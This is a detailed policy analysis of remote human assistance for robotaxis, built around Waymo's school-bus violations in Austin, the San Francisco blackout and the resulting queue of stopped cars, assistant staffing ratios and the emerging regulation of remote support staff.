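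NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

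The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released this preliminary account on 3 March 2026. It did not disclose what the assistant saw, how long the assistant looked or how confident the software was. Conditions were good, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. The assistant was in the United States, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's overseas staff.

Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the sequence of events, without stating a cause. If the software treated those cars as a sign that the signals might be off, that was poor evidence, because drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's school district has recorded thousands of illegal passes this school year, the vast majority involving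 human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet.

### The recall and the violations that followed

Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they passed school buses, but the cause was different. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its signals were still active, because the software wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

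Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. It updated every affected car by 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The update prevents the software from putting the need to get out of the way above the duty to stay stopped. But in the January case, the car stayed where it was until a person replied. The update does not help if the software then accepts a person's wrong answer about the signals.

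The school district had asked Waymo to suspend service while children travelled to and from school. On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA to ask whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had not suspended service, and Axios reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). One on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later began investigating another on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*).

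NHTSA's inquiry into the violations after the update covers 2,895 vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's statement that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. He also gives what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

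It is not publicly known how many of the other violations followed an assistant's answer. If several did, NHTSA will need to examine the questions the vehicles asked and the people who answered them, as well as the update.

### The argument that bad advice is harmless

The companies that replied to Senator Markey defend remote assistance with much the same argument:

1. The ADS keeps control of the vehicle, even while a person is advising it.
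2. It checks all advice against current conditions.
3. It refuses advice that would be unsafe.
4. Bad advice is therefore harmless.

Markey's office wrote that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance, but did not say which step fails. The first premise still holds, since there is no sign that anyone in Michigan steered or braked the car. The second is much weaker, because a vehicle can check a proposed path more easily than it can check an answer to a factual question.

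The ADS can use its lidar and cameras to check a path around a truck for obstacles, regardless of the assistant's answer. It may have no independent way to check other answers, such as a "No" about a bus's signals or a "yes" that lets the car follow temporary markings onto the shoulder.

The companies' wording reflects this difference. In McNamara's reply to Markey, Waymo says its ADS is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions". Motional's example of a safety risk is an object in the planned path. None of the replies gives an example of an ADS rejecting a factual answer.

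The third premise depends on what "unsafe" means. A check for obstacles could have found the lane beside the bus empty and the manoeuvre acceptable. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child hidden from both drivers and sensors may run out. Waymo's best reply, in the recall report, is that its collision avoidance continues to work while a car passes a bus.

A car that stays stopped for a school bus does not have to rely on collision avoidance, which reduces the danger but does not remove it. On 23 January, eleven days after the Austin incident, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told reporters that its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, but it still hit her. She reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Braking probably prevented worse injuries.

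The conclusion therefore holds better for bad advice about where to drive than for bad advice about what a scene means. If the human tells the car something false about the scene, that can remove the car's reason for staying still, and checking for obstacles does not restore it.

### How far a "No" should change the estimate

A car can combine an assistant's answer with its own estimate, rather than simply obeying or ignoring the assistant. Suppose the software estimates a 90 per cent probability that the signals are on, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. These figures are invented, since none of the companies gave Markey an error rate for its staff.

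In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are active in 900 and inactive in 100. Assistants wrongly answer "No" in 18 of the 900 and correctly answer "No" in 98 of the 100. That makes 116 "No" answers, of which 18 are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(active | "No") = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.16

Even when a human assistant answers correctly 98 per cent of the time, a "No" leaves about a 16 per cent chance that children are boarding behind active signals. The table shows how that chance changes with the car's first estimate and the assistant's error rate.

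| Software's estimate that the signals are active | After a "No", 2% error rate | After a "No", 5% error rate | After a "No", 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 16% | 32% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% | 84% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the car's estimate is well calibrated. It also assumes that scenes that confuse the software are no harder than usual for people, which is optimistic. The assistant sees through the car's cameras, so if low sun hides the lights from the cameras, it hides them from the assistant too.

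The software in Austin may have estimated the probability of active signals at well below 90 per cent. The stop does not prove that the estimate was high, because a cautiously designed car should stop even when the estimate is low. If the estimate was 50 per cent and assistants are as reliable as in the example, the "No" reduced the risk to 2 per cent, and the failure lies more with the assistant than with how the car used the answer.

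### Asking again, asking someone else or waiting

Whether a 16 per cent risk is acceptable depends on how harmful an error would be. If waiting has a loss of 10 and passing a bus with active signals has a loss of 1,000, the car should move only if the probability of active signals is below 1 per cent. At 16 per cent, moving has an expected loss of about 155.

Under these assumptions, a single "No" justifies moving only if the software's first estimate was below about 33 per cent. Above that, the car should stay stopped whichever answer it gets, and the company has to either give it a way to get better evidence or let it wait.

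Asking the same assistant again adds little if the picture and wording stay the same, because whatever misled them the first time will probably mislead them again. A second request should at least show something new, such as a close-up of the stop arms or footage of the ten seconds before the bus stopped.

A second assistant helps more. If two people answer "No" and their errors are independent, the probability of active signals falls from 16 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, which is low enough for the car to move. But if half of the 2 per cent error rate comes from pictures that would mislead anyone, two "No" answers leave a risk of almost 9 per cent, and the car should still wait. If one person answers "No" and the other "Yes", the answers cancel out and the estimate returns to 90 per cent.

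The second assistant should not see the first one's answer, since someone who knows a colleague has already said "No" may look less carefully. Showing the second assistant a different camera's view would also help.

At a stopped school bus, waiting is usually the best choice, because the bus will fold in its arms and drive away once the children are aboard. Waiting works less well if the bus is empty and broken down and its driver has left the lights on. A second opinion or a visit from roadside staff is then justified.

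The car should also keep checking after it accepts an answer. Its view of the stop arms normally improves as it approaches the bus, and clear evidence of an extended arm should outweigh a "No" that someone gave when the car was farther away. The software should treat the answer as one piece of evidence and be able to stop the car again.

### How well people read a scene on a screen

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is around a vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. A driver builds it over a journey, while a remote assistant joins partway through and has to build it from video.

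Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people can take in a traffic situation. They showed 34 participants animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars they had seen on a plan of the road and indicated the cars' relative speeds. Placement improved with longer clips but levelled off at about 7 to 12 seconds, while judgment of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

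A few seconds, as in a typical Waymo exchange, may well be enough for an assistant to see whether a bus has its stop arms out, which is a narrower task than reconstructing all the traffic. It is less likely to be enough to judge whether a gap between moving cars will stay open. The assistant's time limit should therefore depend on the question. The ADS can assess speeds better than the assistant because it measures them.

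*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), reports a study in which ten participants watched eight videos of driving on four types of road and described aloud what was happening and what might happen next. They mixed description and prediction freely instead of establishing the facts first. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but the result suggests a risk for remote assistance. For example, an assistant who expects a bus to pull away may report it as ready to go before checking its lights.

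The camera's view limits what anyone can see. A school bus's stop arm is about 45 cm across. From 40 metres away, it would be about 19 pixels wide on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen if the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, but only about six if it is 120 degrees. The narrower view makes the bus's signals easier to read, though the wider one is better for noticing children on the pavement. A still image can also capture a flashing light at a moment when it is off, so a question about signals needs several seconds of video.

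Assistants' expectations also affect their answers. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If nearly every bus that Waymo's cars ask about is parked with its lights off, assistants will get used to answering "No" and may miss a bus with its lights on. Waymo has not published how often the right answer is "Yes".

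### When the vehicle suggests the answer

May Mobility's and Motional's vehicles send a proposed answer along with the question, and Zoox's tool shows assistants what the robotaxi intends to do. This saves time and lets the assistant spot a misunderstanding, but it can also make the assistant's judgment depend on the vehicle's, which the assistant is supposed to check.

The best evidence of this danger comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

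| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If most of the errors repeated the wrong suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists agreed with the system about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their agreement was almost no evidence that it was right. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

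Grading an X-ray is harder than recognising a stop arm, so the effect on remote assistants is probably smaller. The experiment is still a good reason for companies to ask assistants factual questions without showing them the software's answer. Proposed plans are more useful for manoeuvres, where the ADS can at least check the route for obstacles if an assistant approves a plan carelessly.

In Austin, the question as the NTSB quotes it did not suggest an answer, but it had other weaknesses.

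### Writing a better question

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" can mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is a school bus with its signals off. An assistant who cannot see the signals clearly may also say "No" because they have not seen any. Only the first two meanings are reasons for the car to proceed, so the answer needs to show which one the assistant means.

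The wording of a question affects people's answers even when they have all seen the same film. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer (1974), 45 students watched films of car crashes and estimated the speeds. Students asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave an average of 40.8 mph, while those asked with the word "contacted" gave 31.8 mph. The students answered from memory, while an assistant can look at the picture again, but there is no reason to assume that wording doesn't affect answers to live questions.

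A better version would have three separate questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether any red light is flashing and whether a stop arm is out. Each question should include "can't tell" as an answer, and the car should stay stopped if the assistant chooses it. The screen should also show what the car will do after an answer, for example that it will drive past the bus if the assistant confirms the signals are off.

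A "can't tell" button can reduce the danger considerably. Suppose that assistants press it in three-quarters of the cases where they would have wrongly answered "No", and in 5 per cent of the cases where "No" would have been correct. With the same 90 per cent starting estimate, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" drops from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent. However, some cars wait longer than necessary.

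Companies could also ask assistants for evidence, such as marking the folded stop arm on the image before answering "No". An assistant then couldn't answer "No" just because they failed to notice an extended arm. Marking the arm takes a few more seconds, which matters little when the car is already stopped for a bus.

### Training and testing

All seven companies told Markey that they train their remote staff. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. Waymo's trainees work with recordings of real events before they take its certification tests. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations for later training. The Austin case would make a good exercise, because trainees can see in the picture what their colleague missed.

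Passing a test is weak evidence of a low error rate. Someone who answers 20 questions correctly could still have an error rate of 14 per cent, because a person with that rate would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate above 2 per cent with the same confidence, a company would need about 149 correct answers in a row. Certifying assistants separately for each task is still sensible, because it stops someone who has only practised cabin checks from answering a question about a school bus.

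A company can get more data by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work. No real car would act on the replies. Assistants would also see rare scenes, such as active school bus signals, more often. The tests would need to look like ordinary requests, or assistants would take special care only with the tests.

How companies evaluate assistants also affects the quality of their answers. Motional evaluates its staff partly on whether they complete requests and how long they take. Waymo measures correctness as well as handling time, which is better because an assistant who wrongly releases a car can still score well on completion and speed. Companies should not reward speed at all for questions about legal duties to stop.

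Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires remedial training. This keeps someone who has misunderstood a rule from repeating the error, but it gives assistants a reason not to report mistakes that nobody else has noticed. According to Interiano, Aurora investigates why an error occurred, may change its tools, and promises not to retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. A company needs both approaches, because if a confusing question caused the mistake, the next assistant may make it too.

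### Double checks

Second opinions are most valuable when an answer would release a car from a duty to stop. If the first assistant wrongly says that the signals are active, the car just waits unnecessarily, but wrongly saying that they are off can put a child in danger. A company could therefore have a second person check only "No" answers, and keep the car stopped until both agree.

The check could come from a separate source of data instead of another person. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have avoided school buses by using the online apps that track them. HAAS Alert, a company that sends warnings to vehicles, has a system that can warn a driver on the dashboard that a school bus has stopped ahead. Such a warning does not depend on the car's cameras, so it would not be affected by glare or a bad viewing angle that misled the software and the assistant. However, the system covers only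 buses with the equipment, and the absence of a warning would not prove that a bus's signals were off.

Koopman also mentions putting safety drivers in the cars. During school travel times, each car would then have someone who can see the bus directly and keep the brake on. This would be expensive, but the company would need the drivers for only a few hours a day, until it had shown that its cars and remote assistants together could handle school buses. A second remote assistant costs much less, but each question that needs two people leaves one fewer to help the other vehicles in the queue.

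## How many vehicles one person can support

A safety driver supervises one car for a whole shift, while a remote assistant can spend ten seconds on a request about traffic cones and then help a different car, possibly in another city. The number of cars one assistant can support therefore depends on how often each car requests help and how long each response takes.

Researchers who study robot teams call this number *fan-out*. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) estimates it by dividing the time a robot stays active by the time a person must spend on it. A car that needs one minute of help in every hour has a fan-out of 60.

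That is an upper limit because it assumes that the cars take turns. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated people in charge of several drones. When they included the time drones spent waiting for attention, the number one person could handle fell by up to 67 per cent. It still fell by 36 per cent when people dealt only with exceptions, because they did not always realise that a drone needed them. A robotaxi that requests help avoids most of this problem, but it may still have to wait its turn.

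### Waymo's 43 cars per assistant

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. Some reports, including Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, have mistaken the 70 for the whole workforce. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays, illness or training.

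The ratio also counts cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 23,800 miles in an average hour. Assuming the cars in use averaged 15 mph, about 1,590 were on the road at once, or 23 for each assistant.

The ratio may have changed since then. Jalopnik later put Waymo's fleet at over 3,800 vehicles, which would be at least 54 per assistant if there were still 70 assistants, but Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure.

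A higher ratio of vehicles to assistants does not necessarily mean the cars are more capable, because the ratio also depends on staffing. If Waymo halved the number of assistants on duty, its ratio would double, but the cars would drive no better and would wait longer for answers.

The ratio leaves out other staff too. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. These figures can both be right, because remote assistants were only a small part of the operations staff.

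### Ratios in other services

Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that one assistant covered about 20 of its robotaxis and that the company aimed for 30 by the end of the year. However, guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety officers only if the city agrees and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. In Eiheiji, Japan, one person has supervised three slow carts on a former railway line.

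| Service or rule | Vehicles per person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Answers requests; the count includes parked cars |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | About 20, with a target of 30 | Gives remote assistance |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Answers requests from cars in driverless operation |
| Chinese guidelines, 2023 | At most 3 | Acts as a remote safety officer |
| Eiheiji | 3 | Supervises the carts remotely |

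The two lowest ratios apply to people with a supervisor's duties, who cannot attend to dozens of vehicles at once, while the higher ones apply to people who mainly wait for requests. Pony.ai's figure is well above the Chinese limit, so the company and the ministry may be describing different jobs.

Some researchers expect far higher numbers. Hampshire and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond safety drivers*, calculated that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. Their calculation assumes a national system that also supports private cars, most of which are parked at any given moment. The result depends heavily on how often a vehicle runs into trouble, which robotaxi companies do not publish.

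### A queue with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows why a ratio of vehicles to assistants that works on most days can fail within minutes. A fleet has 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle sends one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The company therefore receives 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 assistants busy.

Fifty people would not be enough, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. When several came at once, a queue would form, and nobody would have spare time to clear it. The company therefore employs more than 50. With 70 people on duty, about one request in 200 has to wait, according to a formula that the Danish mathematician Erlang published in 1917 for telephone exchanges. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently.

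Small fleets need many more spare staff for their size. A fleet of 60 vehicles with the same software sends one request a minute on average and needs five people to answer as promptly as the large fleet does. That is 12 vehicles per person, compared with 43 in the large fleet.

Now suppose that every vehicle starts sending two requests an hour. At first 100 requests arrive each minute and 70 people answer 70 of them, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. It grows more slowly later, because a car that is already waiting does not ask about the next intersection. If *B* vehicles are waiting, the others send (3,000 − *B*)/30 requests a minute. After *t* minutes, the number waiting is

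*B* = 900 × (1 − e<sup>−*t*/30</sup>)

| Minutes after requests double | Vehicles waiting | Approximate wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 255 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 569 | 8 minutes |
| 60 | 778 | 11 minutes |
| Many hours | 900 | 13 minutes |

The backlog levels off only when almost a third of the fleet has stopped working. Even if requests return to normal after ten minutes, the assistants need about another 12 to clear the cars already waiting.

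The example doesn't account for cars resolving requests by themselves, which Waymo says happens with the vast majority of requests. This would shorten the queue considerably on an ordinary day, but not if the company has set its cars to wait for a person's confirmation.

Longer answers can overload assistants just as more frequent requests can. If each answer takes two minutes instead of one, the 70 assistants can handle only 35 requests a minute and will fall behind even when requests arrive at the normal rate. Getting a second opinion on every answer would have the same effect.

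### Requests that arrive together

Erlang's formula works well for requests whose causes affect one car at a time, such as a badly parked van. But a power cut, a flood or a street festival can make hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

Suppose a storm prompts 300 extra requests in the same minute, while 50 of the 70 assistants are busy with ordinary ones. The 20 who are free can answer 20 extra requests a minute, so the last car waits about 15 minutes. To answer all the extra requests within a minute, the company would need as many free assistants as there are requests, which is 300 in this case.

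Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied this problem in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, with driverless vehicles as one application. When customers arrive one at a time, a large service needs proportionally less spare staff than a small one, which is why 70 people are enough for 3,000 vehicles in the example. But the researchers found that when batches get larger, the spare staff has to grow in proportion. A company that doubles its fleet in one city roughly doubles the number of cars that a single power cut can affect, so it should not expect its ratio of vehicles to staff to keep improving.

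Cars that request help at the same time may also be blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during San Francisco's blackout. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to proceed while it is still stuck behind another car waiting for help. Someone needs to see the whole street to decide which car should go first, but a system that gives each assistant one request at a time does not provide that view.

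### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars that requested confirmation before crossing stayed put until somebody answered.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Some traffic signals were out from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and started to park its cars or call them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

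Waymo has not published the number of requests, but its other figures suggest that their timing mattered more than their total. The cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). That averages about 11 crossings a minute between noon and 11 p.m. If each confirmation took a minute, a staff of 70 could have confirmed every crossing and still had most of its time for other cities. The requests must have been heavily concentrated, taken much longer than a minute, or gone to a much smaller group of qualified people.

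The sun set at about 4:54 that afternoon, just before the surge. Darkness makes an unlit signal harder to see, and evening traffic was building. Either could have made the cars less certain. Waymo does not discuss the time of day as a cause.

#### Counting the stopped cars

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff had to retrieve the car manually.

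City sources report a larger number of vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote after a hearing on 2 March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. This is almost certainly the number of stops, not cars, because it exceeds the number of Waymo cars in the area. The authority's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

The count of stops is only a rough measure of the disruption. Waymo points out that it includes waits behind other stationary vehicles and delays unrelated to dark signals. But each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the stops totaled at least 53 vehicle-hours. Waymo's representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

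#### The telephone queue

Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The city's emergency management director told the hearing that dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in all (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Mayor Daniel Lurie said he eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

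With 70 assistants who each take a minute per request, one becomes free about every second, so a fire service dispatcher whose call went to the front of the queue would get through almost at once, even with hundreds of cars waiting. The 53-minute wait suggests that the hotline had too few people of its own and that other staff could not take over its calls. Waymo reserves contact with police for its senior team in the United States. This makes sense for maintaining quality, but it leaves fewer people to answer when many calls arrive together.

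#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there treat dead signals with more confidence and send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also introduced a form of triage for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

The blackout marker is probably the most useful of these changes because it removes the cause of the queue. Once a company knows that a whole district has lost power, hundreds of separate confirmations add little. But the cars then rely more on their own software at each intersection, and an error in that software would affect all of them.

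The alert would have been useful that day. The first signals failed about five hours before the surge, and service was suspended almost an hour after it. In the invented queue, the backlog reaches three-quarters of its final size within 42 minutes, so a company has to act in the first few minutes to prevent most of it.

At the hearing, supervisors pressed Waymo about staff numbers and its assistants in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, a product director, replied that the assistants' location had "no implications" for the outage. He is probably right, since an extra tenth of a second of delay in each direction is negligible beside a wait of several minutes. Jain also said that Waymo forecasts demand and can add assistants. That works for a concert or a holiday weekend, but power cuts come without warning, and assistants who are at home cannot start work within minutes.

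A company can reduce demand for assistance faster than it can add staff. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and will take robotaxis out of service or move work to another centre if necessary. Taking cars off the road reduces new requests, but cars already stopped at intersections still need somebody to release them.

### When stopping is the hazard

A Level 4 car that stops and waits is working as designed. Stopping is usually safer for the people inside than driving on when the system is uncertain. But it can endanger someone the car has never detected, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

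According to SFCTA, Waymo's cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes during the San Francisco blackout and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. First responders moved at least two cars themselves. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, told the hearing that crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they get through, remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

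Early on 1 March 2026, a single Waymo car in Austin was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in the path of an ambulance. A police officer had to scan the code on its side and move it manually. Axios reported that Waymo put the whole episode at under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police said the incident had no serious consequences.

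This case shows no apparent shortage of assistants. The officer could get into the car about half a minute after scanning the code, a much faster response than the San Francisco hotline's. Most of the remaining time went to switching off the ADS and driving the car away. A larger remote staff would have helped little, because Waymo's assistants could not steer the car and someone at the scene had to. It is not publicly known whether the car had requested help before the officer arrived.

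The outcome was also partly luck, because the ambulance would have had to wait if there had been no side street or no police officer nearby. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the obstruction an unacceptable operational failure and argued that a system unable to handle sirens in a crisis should be off the road until its maker proves it can. Human drivers would also struggle to meet that standard perfectly, since they sometimes freeze, but they can respond to a shout through the window. Bystanders in Austin shouted at the Waymo without effect.

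#### NHTSA's letter

Four months later, on 8 July, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless systems and reported a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, said such scenes are not rare exceptions and called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency". He asked companies to put resources into a solution immediately and promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month.

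The letter does not name companies or count incidents, so it cannot show how common the interference is or whether it has become more frequent per mile. Morrison is right, however, that a large city has emergency scenes every day. A fleet of thousands of cars will encounter them regularly, even if each car seldom does.

The failures he lists need different remedies. Faster responses from assistants and a hotline that someone answers can shorten the delay when a stopped car blocks an ambulance. But a car that drives past flares into an emergency scene has usually not recognised that it needs help, so it may never request it. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments have proposed sending their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, which would address both problems by keeping cars away before they need help. At the hearing, Waymo was willing to discuss the idea but did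 not commit to it.

A major earthquake would be harder to handle than the blackout, because it could damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Cars might then be unable to send requests at all, however many assistants were on duty. Each car would have to stop somewhere that left room for a fire engine.

### The number the companies withhold

Judging whether 70 assistants are enough requires knowing how often the vehicles request help. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies for that frequency and for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office's first finding was that every company refused to give the frequency.

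The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies measure such things differently. Waymo claimed confidentiality, saying the figures would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. McNamara added in his reply that the raw number of requests does not matter to the performance of the automated driving system, since the cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant answers.

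Markey's office replies that cars which frequently need help are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should be able to find out. The first claim is weaker than the second, because a car programmed to drive cautiously may often request help it rarely needs, and one programmed to take more risks may hardly ever request it. The public still has good reason to want to know how often cars request help, because much of the harm falls on other road users when the assistants fall behind.

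McNamara's objection to a raw count of requests is valid. But Markey also asked how often human input changed the car's plan, and that figure would exclude every request the car resolved by itself. If most requests are harmless precautions, Waymo could show this most easily by publishing both numbers.

Cruise did publish such numbers, though only under pressure. In November 2023, a month after the dragging accident in San Francisco, The New York Times reported that workers assisted its vehicles every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise replied that its cars had one assistance session every four to five miles and were in a session for 2 to 4 per cent of their time on the road. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, said many sessions ended before a person had looked at them. Waymo now makes the same point, but Cruise also gave the figures.

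The figures also show how much spare time Cruise's assistants had. An assistant with 15 cars that each needed help 2 per cent of the time would be busy for 30 per cent of a shift. With 20 cars at 4 per cent, the assistant would be busy for 80 per cent of it, with little time to handle a surge in requests. Many readers nevertheless took the disclosure as evidence that people were secretly driving the cars, and other companies may have concluded that such openness was not worthwhile.

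If Waymo's cars asked for help once every 4.5 miles, as Cruise's once did, four million miles a week would produce about 890,000 requests. Each of the 70 assistants on duty would receive about 76 an hour, or one every 48 seconds. That would be manageable if most requests were resolved without help and the rest took a few seconds each. Waymo's actual rate may be far lower, but its ratio of 43 cars per assistant does not prove that.

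A more informative disclosure would give how many requests people answered per thousand miles, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, and the longest waits in the busiest hour of the year. An annual average would almost completely hide an evening like 20 December. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could produce most of these figures without new measurements.

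The company has also made an exception to confidentiality. On 9 January it claimed confidentiality for its data on stoppages during the blackout, but three weeks later it voluntarily released the total. It has still not disclosed how many requests its cars sent that evening or how long they waited for an answer.

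## What the law requires of the human

No federal law in the United States requires Waymo to disclose how many requests its cars send, or even to have anyone on duty to answer them. California, Germany and several other jurisdictions regulate the people who support driverless vehicles. Their laws differ on whether a person must be available, whether that person must watch the vehicle, what they may do to it, and who is responsible for the result.

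### The missing federal rule

The US federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states license drivers and write traffic law. A remote assistant is neither a vehicle part nor a driver, and no federal standard covered remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report in 2026.

On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation released AV 5.0, a national strategy for automated vehicles. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (The Legal 500, 2026) that the strategy creates no binding duties but previews new rules. One planned step is an advance notice on performance standards for ADSs. Agencies use such notices to collect comments before proposing a rule, so a binding standard is probably years away.

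A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in August would require a 24-hour emergency hotline. It would also give the federal regulator NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency crews. Holland & Knight does not expect Congress to act on it this session. The bill is mainly about police officers and firefighters who need to reach a company, rather than vehicles that request help with obstacles such as traffic cones.

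*US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that federal regulators are also considering whether to drop the steering-wheel requirement for fully driverless vehicles. Changing this equipment rule would affect what people can do. The police officer who cleared the Waymo from the ambulance's path in Austin did so by driving it. If a car has no controls, someone needs to be able to move it remotely.

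NHTSA can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, so the manufacturer is responsible for its software. The agency does not license remote assistants, limit their powers or decide how many of them a fleet needs.

### California's rules for remote staff

California has the most detailed American rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some in, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

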